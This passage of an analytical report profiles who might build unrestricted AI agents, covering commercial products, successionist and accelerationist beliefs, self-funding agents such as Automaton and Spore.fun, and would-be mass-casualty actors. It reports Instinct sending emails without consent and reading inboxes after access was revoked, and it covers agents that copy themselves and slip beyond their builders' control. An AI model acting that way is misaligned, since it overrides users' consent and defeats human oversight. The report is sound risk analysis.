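| Check before acting | A separate check | A second agent, Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or asks the user |
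| Logins | Can sign in through a password manager; the user must change passwords personally | Can use stored passwords without seeing them |
| Ways to follow the work | A live view of its activity; the user can redirect or pause it | A full record of what it has done and plans to do |

Neither product is an unrestricted agent, and both companies spent money on replacing some of the approvals they left out. Meta's executives gave much the same reason as Anthropic for leaving them out. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they worry that people who must approve every small action will start approving without thinking.

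OpenAI has nevertheless loosened its limits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, its earlier product stopped at a login page and asked the user to take over. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in by themselves. At launch, customers on the Enterprise plan had to switch Dots on. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that from 18 November, seven weeks later, Dots were on unless an administrator opted out. On 2 December, OpenAI also extended Dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan.

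Competition is only one possible reason. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports that Dots needed too much computing power for a wider release until OpenAI made its models more efficient, and that the company often releases products to subscribers on its most expensive plans first. Using a password manager may also be safer than typing a password into a browser that an agent controls. The timing fits both the race model and an ordinary product launch.

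Instinct, from the startup Spear Street Technology, fits the model better. During private testing in August 2026, it sent emails without its users' consent and kept reading inboxes after they had revoked its access, according to OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, which draws on TechCrunch, attributes the account of an unapproved email to a single user and adds that strangers could easily trick the agent with phishing. The faults may have been bugs rather than a decision to skip consent. But Instinct was working in testers' real inboxes before the faults were fixed, while Spear Street was short of computing power and about to face competition from Meta.

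ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026) repeats a description of Instinct as "OpenClaw for normal people" and reports that it combines other companies' models with some extra training. Other firms sold OpenClaw itself, the free hobbyist scaffold, to people who couldn't install it. Moonshot's Kimi Claw, released in February 2026, ran an OpenClaw agent on the company's servers, so customers needed only a browser tab. Nvidia was selling to businesses, so its NemoClaw, announced a month later, put OpenClaw inside a sandbox with rules about what it could reach.

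A product's default settings show only part of the autonomy it offers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business* explains that these agents ask by default before they change anything in a connected app, but that customers can choose "Never ask" for some apps. A profile should record the loosest setting an ordinary customer can choose as well as the default.

### How much developers publish about safety

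For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. They searched public documents for 45 facts about each agent and asked the developers for corrections.

Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with what the index calls frontier levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed those four.

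These counts cover only what companies published, and a company may test an agent without telling anyone. Nearly all the agents ran on models from a few companies. Those companies may have tested their models, but testing a model alone doesn't show what it does with a browser and a credit card. The sample predates Dots, Muse and Instinct. It consists of prominent products, so it probably makes the market as a whole look better than it is.

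The index suggests that customers can't compare agents on safety as they can on speed or price. In the race model, precautions bring a team no extra customers. That assumption looks fairly realistic for a market in which five out of six developers release products without published test results.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

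Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the commitment with a promise to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

The first reason is the competitive pressure described in the race model, except that it requires no enmity between developers. Suppose a developer rates its own safety at 0.8 and its closest rival's at 0.6. Even if it doesn't otherwise care who wins, it will want to stay ahead because it considers itself safer, and it would accept any cut to its own safety that leaves it above 0.6. Every developer can reason this way as long as each believes it is the most careful.

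It is harder to tell how much the change affected what Anthropic did. Nine months later it delayed a training run and paused general releases, though no binding promise required it to do either. So the company still holds back at times, but outsiders can no longer use a written rule to predict when. The case concerns model training and offers little evidence about approval settings. It is evidence that a developer known for caution feels the pressure, but weaker evidence of how much the pressure would change its behavior.

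OpenAI also shows why a company shouldn't be given a single label, such as cautious or hasty, based on one decision. It announced Dots less than a day after delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra.

### Who pays for restraint

Some customers want limits and will pay for them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, written for business buyers, presents human approval as the default for any action that changes data. Meta advertises that Muse has protections "no other agent provides". A company's security department can refuse to buy an agent that lacks such controls, but consumers mostly notice whether the agent completed the task, such as booking a restaurant.

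Other companies can block an agent from their services. Axios reports that the reservation service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the startup Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold. An agent is less useful when websites block it, so the threat of being blocked affects even a startup that doesn't care about its reputation.

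Courts have been willing to hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The payment of about C$800 was too small to change any company's plans, but the principle matters more because it would probably also make it hard for a company to blame its autonomous agent.

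Insurers have started to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business that buys an agent may then have to bear any losses itself, which gives it a reason to ask for approvals and logs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, sells insurance for agents that pass an audit against its own safety standard. Such insurance would reward careful developers directly, but the market for it is young.

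The evidence on investors is less encouraging. About a month after the complaints about Instinct, Spear Street raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, according to *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026). Investors evidently thought the faults could be fixed or were unimportant next to the demand. A stock market listing could change this for the largest developers, since a company must tell buyers of its shares about serious risks. Anthropic's prospectus was already in the news by late September, according to *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots* (Oreskovic, 2026). But shareholders also expect growth, and an agent that does more is easier to sell.

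These pressures give companies a commercial reason to restrain their agents when harm affects the company or its customers. An unwanted purchase leads to a complaint and a refund. But if an agent harasses a stranger or slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe, the customer may never find out, so companies have the strongest commercial reason to prevent the smaller harms.

### Which companies punishment can deter

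A startup with few assets is hard to deter because it can't lose more than it owns, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. The prospect of a large gain makes it even harder to deter. Suppose a startup has $5 million left, and removing approvals for its agent's actions would raise its chance of becoming a $100 million company from 10% to 20%. The expected gain is $10 million. A lawsuit that was certain to take everything it has would cost it only $5 million, so no fine would deter it.

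A large company has more to lose. If the same change would earn it $100 million but carried a 1% chance of a scandal costing $20 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million and it should keep the approvals. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why success may make a company easier to deter. With $1 billion in the bank, Spear Street is a much better target for a lawsuit than it was in August, although its founders and investors still risk only what they have put in.

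Three sets of duties apply to AI developers in the United States and Europe. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will burn through $45 billion this year, or about $1 million every 12 minutes.

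Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate rule, which also applies to small companies, requires systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI.

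The White House commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to tell how demanding the audits will be.

| Company | SB 53 | EU duties for systemic-risk models | White House commitments |
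|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Very likely | For models it offers in the EU | Signed |
| Moonshot | Unclear for its newest models | Unclear for its newest models | Not a signatory |
| Spear Street Technology | Probably not | Probably not | Not a signatory |
| Small firm selling hosted OpenClaw | No | No | Not a signatory |

The entries for Moonshot are uncertain because the thresholds depend on computing power, which the company doesn't have to disclose publicly. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is below both thresholds, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger model. Spear Street is probably not covered by either law because it builds on models that others trained. It could in principle become a model developer itself, but only by doing a great deal of extra training.

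The duties therefore fall mainly on companies that make powerful models, although a startup that makes none may release the least restricted agent. None of the three sets a general rule requiring a person to approve an agent's purchases or emails. Ordinary consumer, privacy and contract law still applies to the startups, usually after something has gone wrong.

If a startup rents a closed model, the supplier could cut off access, which would hurt the startup more quickly than a lawsuit. This risk is smaller for a startup that can switch to an open-weight model of similar quality. But it would still need hosting, payment services and access to other companies' websites, and it could lose any of these.

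The profile separates startups from large companies because they differ most in what they could lose. The tiers come from Zhang, and the other entries are judgements based mainly on the products and companies above.

| Part | Startup built on others' models | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Tier 3, or tier 4 if it trains models further | Tier 4–5 |
| Money | Tier 4–5; far more after a large funding round | Tier 5 |
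| Organization | Tier 2–4 | Tier 5 |
| Motive | Growth and survival; offers what larger firms withhold | Market share; fear that a less careful rival will lead |
| Attitude to harm | Often hasn't looked for it; accepts some risk to users' data | Knows of the main risks and accepts some of them |
| Deterrability by punishment | Low while it has little to lose, moderate once it is well funded | High for harms that a court or customer can trace to it, lower for shared or catastrophic risks |
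| Deterrability by denial | High while it depends on a closed model, moderate on an open one | Low; it controls its own models, though it still needs chips and access to websites |

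## Accelerationists and successionists

Some people want AI agents to have more freedom because of their beliefs about AI's future, whether or not they could sell such agents. They may believe that AI should arrive sooner because it will do people so much good, that AI may rightly replace humanity, or that agents should own themselves and act without asking permission. Some people hold all three beliefs, and critics often treat them as a single ideology, but only the belief in self-ownership is directly about what kind of agent to build. None of these beliefs amounts to wanting mass death, which motivates a different group.

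### Faster AI for people's sake

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI can save many lives, so slowing it down will cause deaths, which he called a form of murder. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would lead to about 3.1 million preventable deaths.

Critics reply that a delay could also save lives by making AI safer. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if a year of extra safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8.2 million lives on average. With these invented numbers, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. Accelerationists tend to doubt that it would, because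 they think rivals would carry on and developers learn to fix AI partly by releasing it.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on social media in 2022 and combines this argument with a kind of faith. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion". Followers believe that the universe tends towards more intelligent systems, and they want to help it along even if that harms humanity. On its website, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the movement professes "no affinity for biological humans". But even if the universe does tend that way, it doesn't follow that people ought to help.

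Someone who puts "e/acc" in a social media profile might mean either argument or simply find the label funny. Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he also wrote in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of their technology.

### AI in humanity's place

Successionists believe that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this view in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his AI research, uses the same comparison. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* recounts an interview in which Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Sutton also said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human understanding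 and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that developers should aim for a "worthy successor". In a WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an AI so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In his best argument, he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If conscious experience is what makes the universe valuable, and AI could spread it much further than people can, then insisting on human control looks like prejudice in favour of one's own species.

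The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that an AI could outcompete humanity without being conscious, or without caring about art or philosophy, and those things would then be lost. He doesn't rule out a good successor, but he thinks one won't appear by default. He also imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He argues that people would be right to fight back even if the aliens were more advanced and fully conscious, because humans have a right to their lives. Vox objects more fundamentally that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans could be worse bearers of value than AI.

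Faggella and Alexander agree that merely removing restrictions from an agent built from current models would not make it a worthy successor, so a consistent follower of Faggella has a reason not to release one. Sutton applies less of a quality test. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he has asked why an AI that becomes smarter than people, and then could become more powerful than them, shouldn't do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that some successionists explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction but still accept that future digital species could replace humanity as it is now.

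Two other groups are easy to confuse with successionists. Transhumanists want people to improve themselves with technology, perhaps by merging with AI or uploading their minds. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many of them also want posthumans to replace our species but reject AI succession because they expect to become the posthumans. "Handoverists" want humanity to survive in comfort while a benevolent AI directs its future. A profile should record which of these views a person holds, since someone who hopes to live for centuries has a strong reason to fear an agent that nobody controls.

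### How common the views are

In September 2025, Faggella held a Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. About 100 people had attended an earlier one in a San Francisco mansion, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Sigal Samuel, who covered the New York event for Vox, had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former congressman, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

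Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He expected only some people to survive the change. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her reporting shows that it has reached people inside the labs, but not how many of their colleagues agree, because an event about replacing humanity attracts people who like the idea. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer whom Landymore also quotes, thinks that few people hold the belief but that those who do are in very influential positions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) doubts that successionism is common, despite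 having overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

There doesn't seem to be a survey of AI developers on succession. The closest figure is Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside AI companies. Williams (2026) repeats the estimate in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. But Teslo wrote the essay containing the estimate only three weeks after moving to San Francisco. The estimate also doesn't count successionists, because supporters of handover want humans to survive.

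The general public is much less keen. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults, in which 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Successionists know their view is taboo and may keep quiet about it, so they could be undercounted. Social media has the opposite bias, because shocking opinions attract attention there and people sometimes exaggerate theirs.

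### Automaton

Most of the people above aren't known for building agents. Verdon's company, for example, works on efficient computers. The projects closest to an unrestricted agent come from people who think agents should support and govern themselves. In 2026, Conway Research released *Automaton*, a free program for running such an agent. Conway Research complains in the documentation that people have built minds that can think for themselves but can't rent a $5 server.

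The best argument for self-ownership is that an agent with bills to pay must do useful work, because it earns money only when people choose to buy that work. The main reply, from Qu and colleagues, is that crime may pay better than honest work, so an agent that adjusts its methods to earn more could drift into fraud or spam even if its builder never intended it. It would also be hard to find anyone responsible for an agent that had changed itself and spread beyond its builder's control.

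To start an automaton, a person installs the program, gives it a name and writes its first instruction. The program generates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to get access to computing, so it needs no human account. It then runs the usual agent loop with access to a command line, files, web domains and payments. A separate scheduled program, the "heartbeat", monitors the automaton's balance even while the main loop is paused.

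The balance determines how the agent runs. With enough money, it uses a frontier model. When money is short, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. When it has almost none left, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for income, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

An automaton can edit its own code and install new tools while running. The software logs every change, and the person who started the automaton has the right to inspect them all. An automaton that does well can copy itself by renting a new machine, putting money in the copy's wallet and writing the copy's first instruction. The copy then has to earn the money it needs to keep running.

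Every automaton and every copy gets three rules, each of which overrides the ones after it:

1. Never harm a human or break into another system without authorization, even if the alternative is to stop running. When in doubt, do nothing.
2. Earn money only through honest work that others willingly pay for.
3. Never deceive anyone or deny being an AI, but don't feel obliged to obey strangers, and guard your reasoning and instructions against manipulation.

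Because of these rules, the standard version isn't fully unrestricted, even though nobody approves its steps. The agent can't edit the rules, but the licence allows anyone to copy the program and change them before running it. Conway's hosting service offers Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which have their developers' safeguards, as well as the open-weight Kimi K2.5. As with OpenClaw, how restricted the agent is depends heavily on the user's choices.

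An agent is under the most pressure to break the rules when it is nearly out of money. The documentation describes an agent in that state as "seeking any path to revenue", but the rules require it to stop rather than cheat. Conway Research presents no test of how often agents obey them.

Its documentation also does not include any record of what automatons have earned. A creator can top up an agent's balance by typing a command, so an automaton that has run for months may still be running on its creator's money. To show that an automaton supports itself, someone would have to publish its income, its costs and every top-up.

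### Spore.fun

The fate of Spore.fun's agents is better documented. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, which provides sealed processors, launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in digital evolution. Each agent created a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency with no purpose beyond speculation, and promoted it on X. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, had to delete itself.

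Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months, collecting blockchain records and 17,214 of the original agent's posts. They also interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 none of them was still running, but the original agent was. Its coin was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

At a dollar an hour, that balance would pay for 13 years of operation, assuming the agent could turn it all into cash. But the money came from speculators, and most of the agents in this experiment failed to survive even in a market that one developer remembered as "so hot". Their income is weak evidence of whether an agent could cover its costs by doing useful work.

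Snipers, some of them automated, caused a lot of the trouble. These traders watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the supply as soon as a coin appeared. A hasty patch spread the money across seven possible launches, which annoyed legitimate buyers, and a later version abandoned any launch that attracted suspicious buying. The developers presumably wrote these fixes, so people still did some of the adapting for agents that were meant to operate on their own. Strangers could also influence the agents, because each agent stored the replies it received on X and used them later.

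### Why self-support is difficult

Qu and colleagues set out the condition for an agent to pay its own way. Its expected income over a period, $E[R]$, must at least cover its operating costs:

$$E[R] \geq C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{hosting}} + C_{\text{fees}} + C_{\text{retries}}$$

The last term is the money the agent wastes on failed attempts. Their examples suggest that the margin can be small. One agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another company's model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that model would have about $32 left for everything else.

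Cheaper models will help with the costs. The other obstacles that Qu and colleagues found have more to do with the agent's surroundings:

- Most benchmarks give an agent one task at a time, so good scores don't show that it can find work and get paid month after month.
- Websites use identity checks and other measures to keep out automated accounts, and may ban an agent they detect.
- Strangers can trick an agent into sending them its money.
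- Prices and rules change, and an agent that adjusts to last week's results may spoil a method that was working.

All of this makes a long-lived, self-supporting agent harder to produce than an unrestricted one with a human sponsor. For now, the easiest way for a believer in agent freedom to create an unrestricted agent is to pay its running costs. Researchers test directly whether models can copy themselves to new machines.

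### Influence without building

Accelerationists and successionists probably affect who builds agents more through money, politics and their jobs than through anything they release themselves. Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey made as performance art and that later issued a meme coin briefly worth $1 billion on paper. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. The fund could have the larger effect, because it has far more money and a change in the law would affect every builder.

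Investors also help decide which models become public. In 2023 Andreessen's firm led a funding round for Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Anyone can use published weights, including people whose views the investors would find repellent. Most companies that release weights do so to win customers and developers, so their business plans are a better guide to the next release than their founders' philosophy.

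A successionist who works at a leading lab has access that hobbyists lack. One employee can't release a product alone but can argue for looser limits, and a small change to an agent's default settings may affect millions of users. An employee could also steal a model's weights. Controls that stop any single person from copying the weights work regardless of that person's beliefs, so they are more reliable than trying to identify employees with worrying opinions.

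### Inferring intent from opinion

Someone who would welcome an AI successor is not necessarily trying to build one, though people who write about this group often assume so. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk may have meant what he posted, but xAI, the company he founded, sells Grok Bot, which still stops to ask for approval.

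People also build advanced AI without wanting it to take control. OpenClaw's creator had no grand theory, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists people at leading labs who reject handing control to AI, including Jan Leike and Boaz Barak. He argues that the labs nevertheless have no workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems. If he is right, people who sincerely oppose AI rule could still help bring it about.

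Suppose that 1,000 people with the necessary skills are successionists, and that one in 200 of them would build an unrestricted agent. Suppose that another million people have the skills but are not successionists, and that one in 10,000 of them would build one. Successionists would then be 50 times as likely as the others to build an agent, but 995 of the 1,000 would not, and 100 of the 105 builders would come from the other group. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds whenever successionists are rare and other motives are common.

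As in the case of ChaosGPT, sacrifices and irreversible actions are better evidence of motive than words. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the money that an agent and its copies earn: the copies can keep it all, share one wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax. A developer who collects a tax probably wants an income, whereas one who gives up both the money and the ability to stop the agent has shown commitment to its independence. Even then, there may be a commercial motive. Conway sells computing to its automatons, and Phala rented computing to Spore.fun's agents, so both gain from having more agents that pay for their own computing.

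### What would deter them

Most accelerationists and successionists should be easy to deter from anything clearly illegal, because they tend to use their own names and have careers, companies or investors to lose. But they have little to fear from current law. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for systemic-risk models don't cover a scaffold like Automaton. Bengio told Jacobin that what Page and Sutton want "should be criminalized". A workable law would have to target building or releasing dangerous systems, since expressing the opinion is protected speech in many countries.

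The threat of punishment is less of a deterrent to a few people with strong convictions. Someone who sees AI succession as the most important event in cosmic history may place an enormous value on the gain from building an unrestricted agent, which is $G$ in Becker's formula. Qu and colleagues add that anonymous builders and people running open-ended experiments may not fear the law when an agent costs little to launch. They think regulation would reduce the number of self-sovereign agents without eliminating them.

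Denying service is more promising against these few, because hosts, model developers and websites can each cut an agent off. An agent that runs an open model and pays in cryptocurrency can sometimes move elsewhere, but each move costs money it may not have. Because Automaton relies on Conway's own servers, Conway can stop most of the agents that use them.

The profile below separates people who promote these ideas from the few who build agents because of them. Its tiers are Zhang's, and the rest is judgement based on few cases.

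| Part | Advocate, funder or lab employee | Builder of self-owning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Any tier; lab researchers reach tier 5 | Tier 3; tier 1–2 for someone who runs a finished program |
| Money | Any tier; leading investors are far into tier 5 | Tier 1 to run one agent, tier 3 or above to run a platform |
| Organization | From one person to a large firm | One person or a small team |
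| Motive | Faster progress, or a successor to humanity | Belief in agents' independence, curiosity, sales of computing |
| Attitude to harm | Accelerationists mostly think critics overstate it; some successionists accept human extinction | Knows of some risks and writes rules against them, but accepts that the rules may fail |
| Deterrability by punishment | High for most, low for a committed few | Moderate if named, low if anonymous |
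| Deterrability by denial | High for lab employees where nobody can copy weights alone; low for political influence | Moderate; hosts and model developers can cut the agent off, but it may find others |

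## People who would want an agent to cause mass harm

A few people want to kill others in very large numbers, and an unrestricted agent might one day help them do it. They would build or use one in order to cause harm, whereas most other builders regard the harm their agents could cause as a side effect or don't think about it.

Bengio thinks the fastest way a rogue AI could arise is for someone who wants to cause mass harm to build one. Once the method is known, a person with the skills and equipment could give an agent the goal of destroying humanity. They might do so out of anger at an injustice, out of hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or a cult, or because of sociopathy or a psychotic episode. Bengio thinks the damage such people do today is limited because they are fairly rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. Public instructions for building a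 rogue AI would give them the means.

### Who would press the button

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person must want everyone else to die and be willing to die too. This rules out most violent groups. States and political terrorists want to change the world, so they need it to continue, and even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

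Apart from states and superintelligent AI itself, Torres describes three types:

- **People with a private grievance.** Torres thinks the two teenagers behind the 1999 Columbine school massacre would have pressed the button, and that this type may have the most potential members.
- **Radical environmentalists.** Nearly all environmental movements are peaceful, but a few people have thought nature would be better off without humans or without industry. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end technological civilization. RISE, a Chicago group from the 1970s, sought to destroy humanity, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*.
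- **Apocalyptic believers.** They think the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) adds negative utilitarians, who believe that morality is about minimizing suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that this view seems to require a "world-exploder", since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. He meant this as an objection to the theory. Holding the theory is very weak evidence that someone wants to destroy the world.

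Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone including its own members. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed only themselves, while Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, expected its followers to survive the apocalypse. A group that expects to survive has reason to fear an agent nobody can control, though it could still release one if it misjudged what the agent would do. A profile should therefore record the goal as well as the motive. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four goals: killing much of the population, destroying civilization, triggering a great war, and causing extinction.

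### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them too. He argues that human characters and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would be more than 8,200.

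The fraction is a guess, and it applies to a world in which mass destruction has become easy, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Presumably far fewer people would spend years on a difficult project to cause such destruction.

Bostrom doubts that reducing their number would help much, because nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would need for a catastrophe. It might take thousands, or one might be enough. Halving the group prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed happens to lie between the new size and the old one. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. The chance that halving the group makes the difference is then

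$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 10^6} \approx 5\%$$

Across three powers of ten, the reduction in risk is 10%, which fits Bostrom's estimate that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, is more hopeful and proposes deradicalization. Bostrom sees some value in screening while a technology is new and only people in certain laboratories can use it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

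Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death and had money and scientists, so it is the best historical test of how far such a group can get. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would help avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

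The Japanese government estimated Aum Shinrikyo's assets at about $1 billion, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Followers handed over their possessions, and the cult also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants and sold the bathwater of its leader, Shoko Asahara. It was organized like a government, with 24 ministries and similar bodies. The science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. The chief scientist, an organic chemist, reportedly joined because the cult had better laboratories than his university. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out attacks, and many of the others who helped probably didn't know what they were working on.

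| Programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Repeated releases in 1990 and 1993, with no known human casualties |
| Chemical weapons | Several failed assassinations, but sarin, a nerve agent, killed people on more than one occasion |
| Nuclear weapons | Bought land in Australia to look for uranium; built nothing |
| Rifles | Planned to make up to 1,000; police found parts and some finished guns |
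| Lasers and earthquake machines | Research trips and an attempted theft; built nothing |

The worst attack, a sarin release on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 13 people and sickened up to 5,000. Bergen (2026), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that even well-funded terrorists with real scientific knowledge produced only "weapons of mass disruption".

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and letters from the cult's former leaders to find out what had gone wrong. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, attributes the failure about equally to the cult's bungling and the difficulty of the task. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism it worked with, and later steps would probably have failed anyway. The head of its biological programme had studied virology but lacked practical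 experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, who led the project, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

The cult also lost interest in projects quickly, and secrecy made its work harder. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that someone would trace the purchases. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a land deal, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

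Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers from the cult's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than people had supposed. Bleek is less reassured, because the cult kept trying after each failure and a future group may be more competent.

### What an agent would change

The most obvious way an agent could help is with knowledge, by spotting errors that an inexperienced team would miss. It is less clear how much this helps in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading chatbots with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks,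 compared with five of the 76 without.

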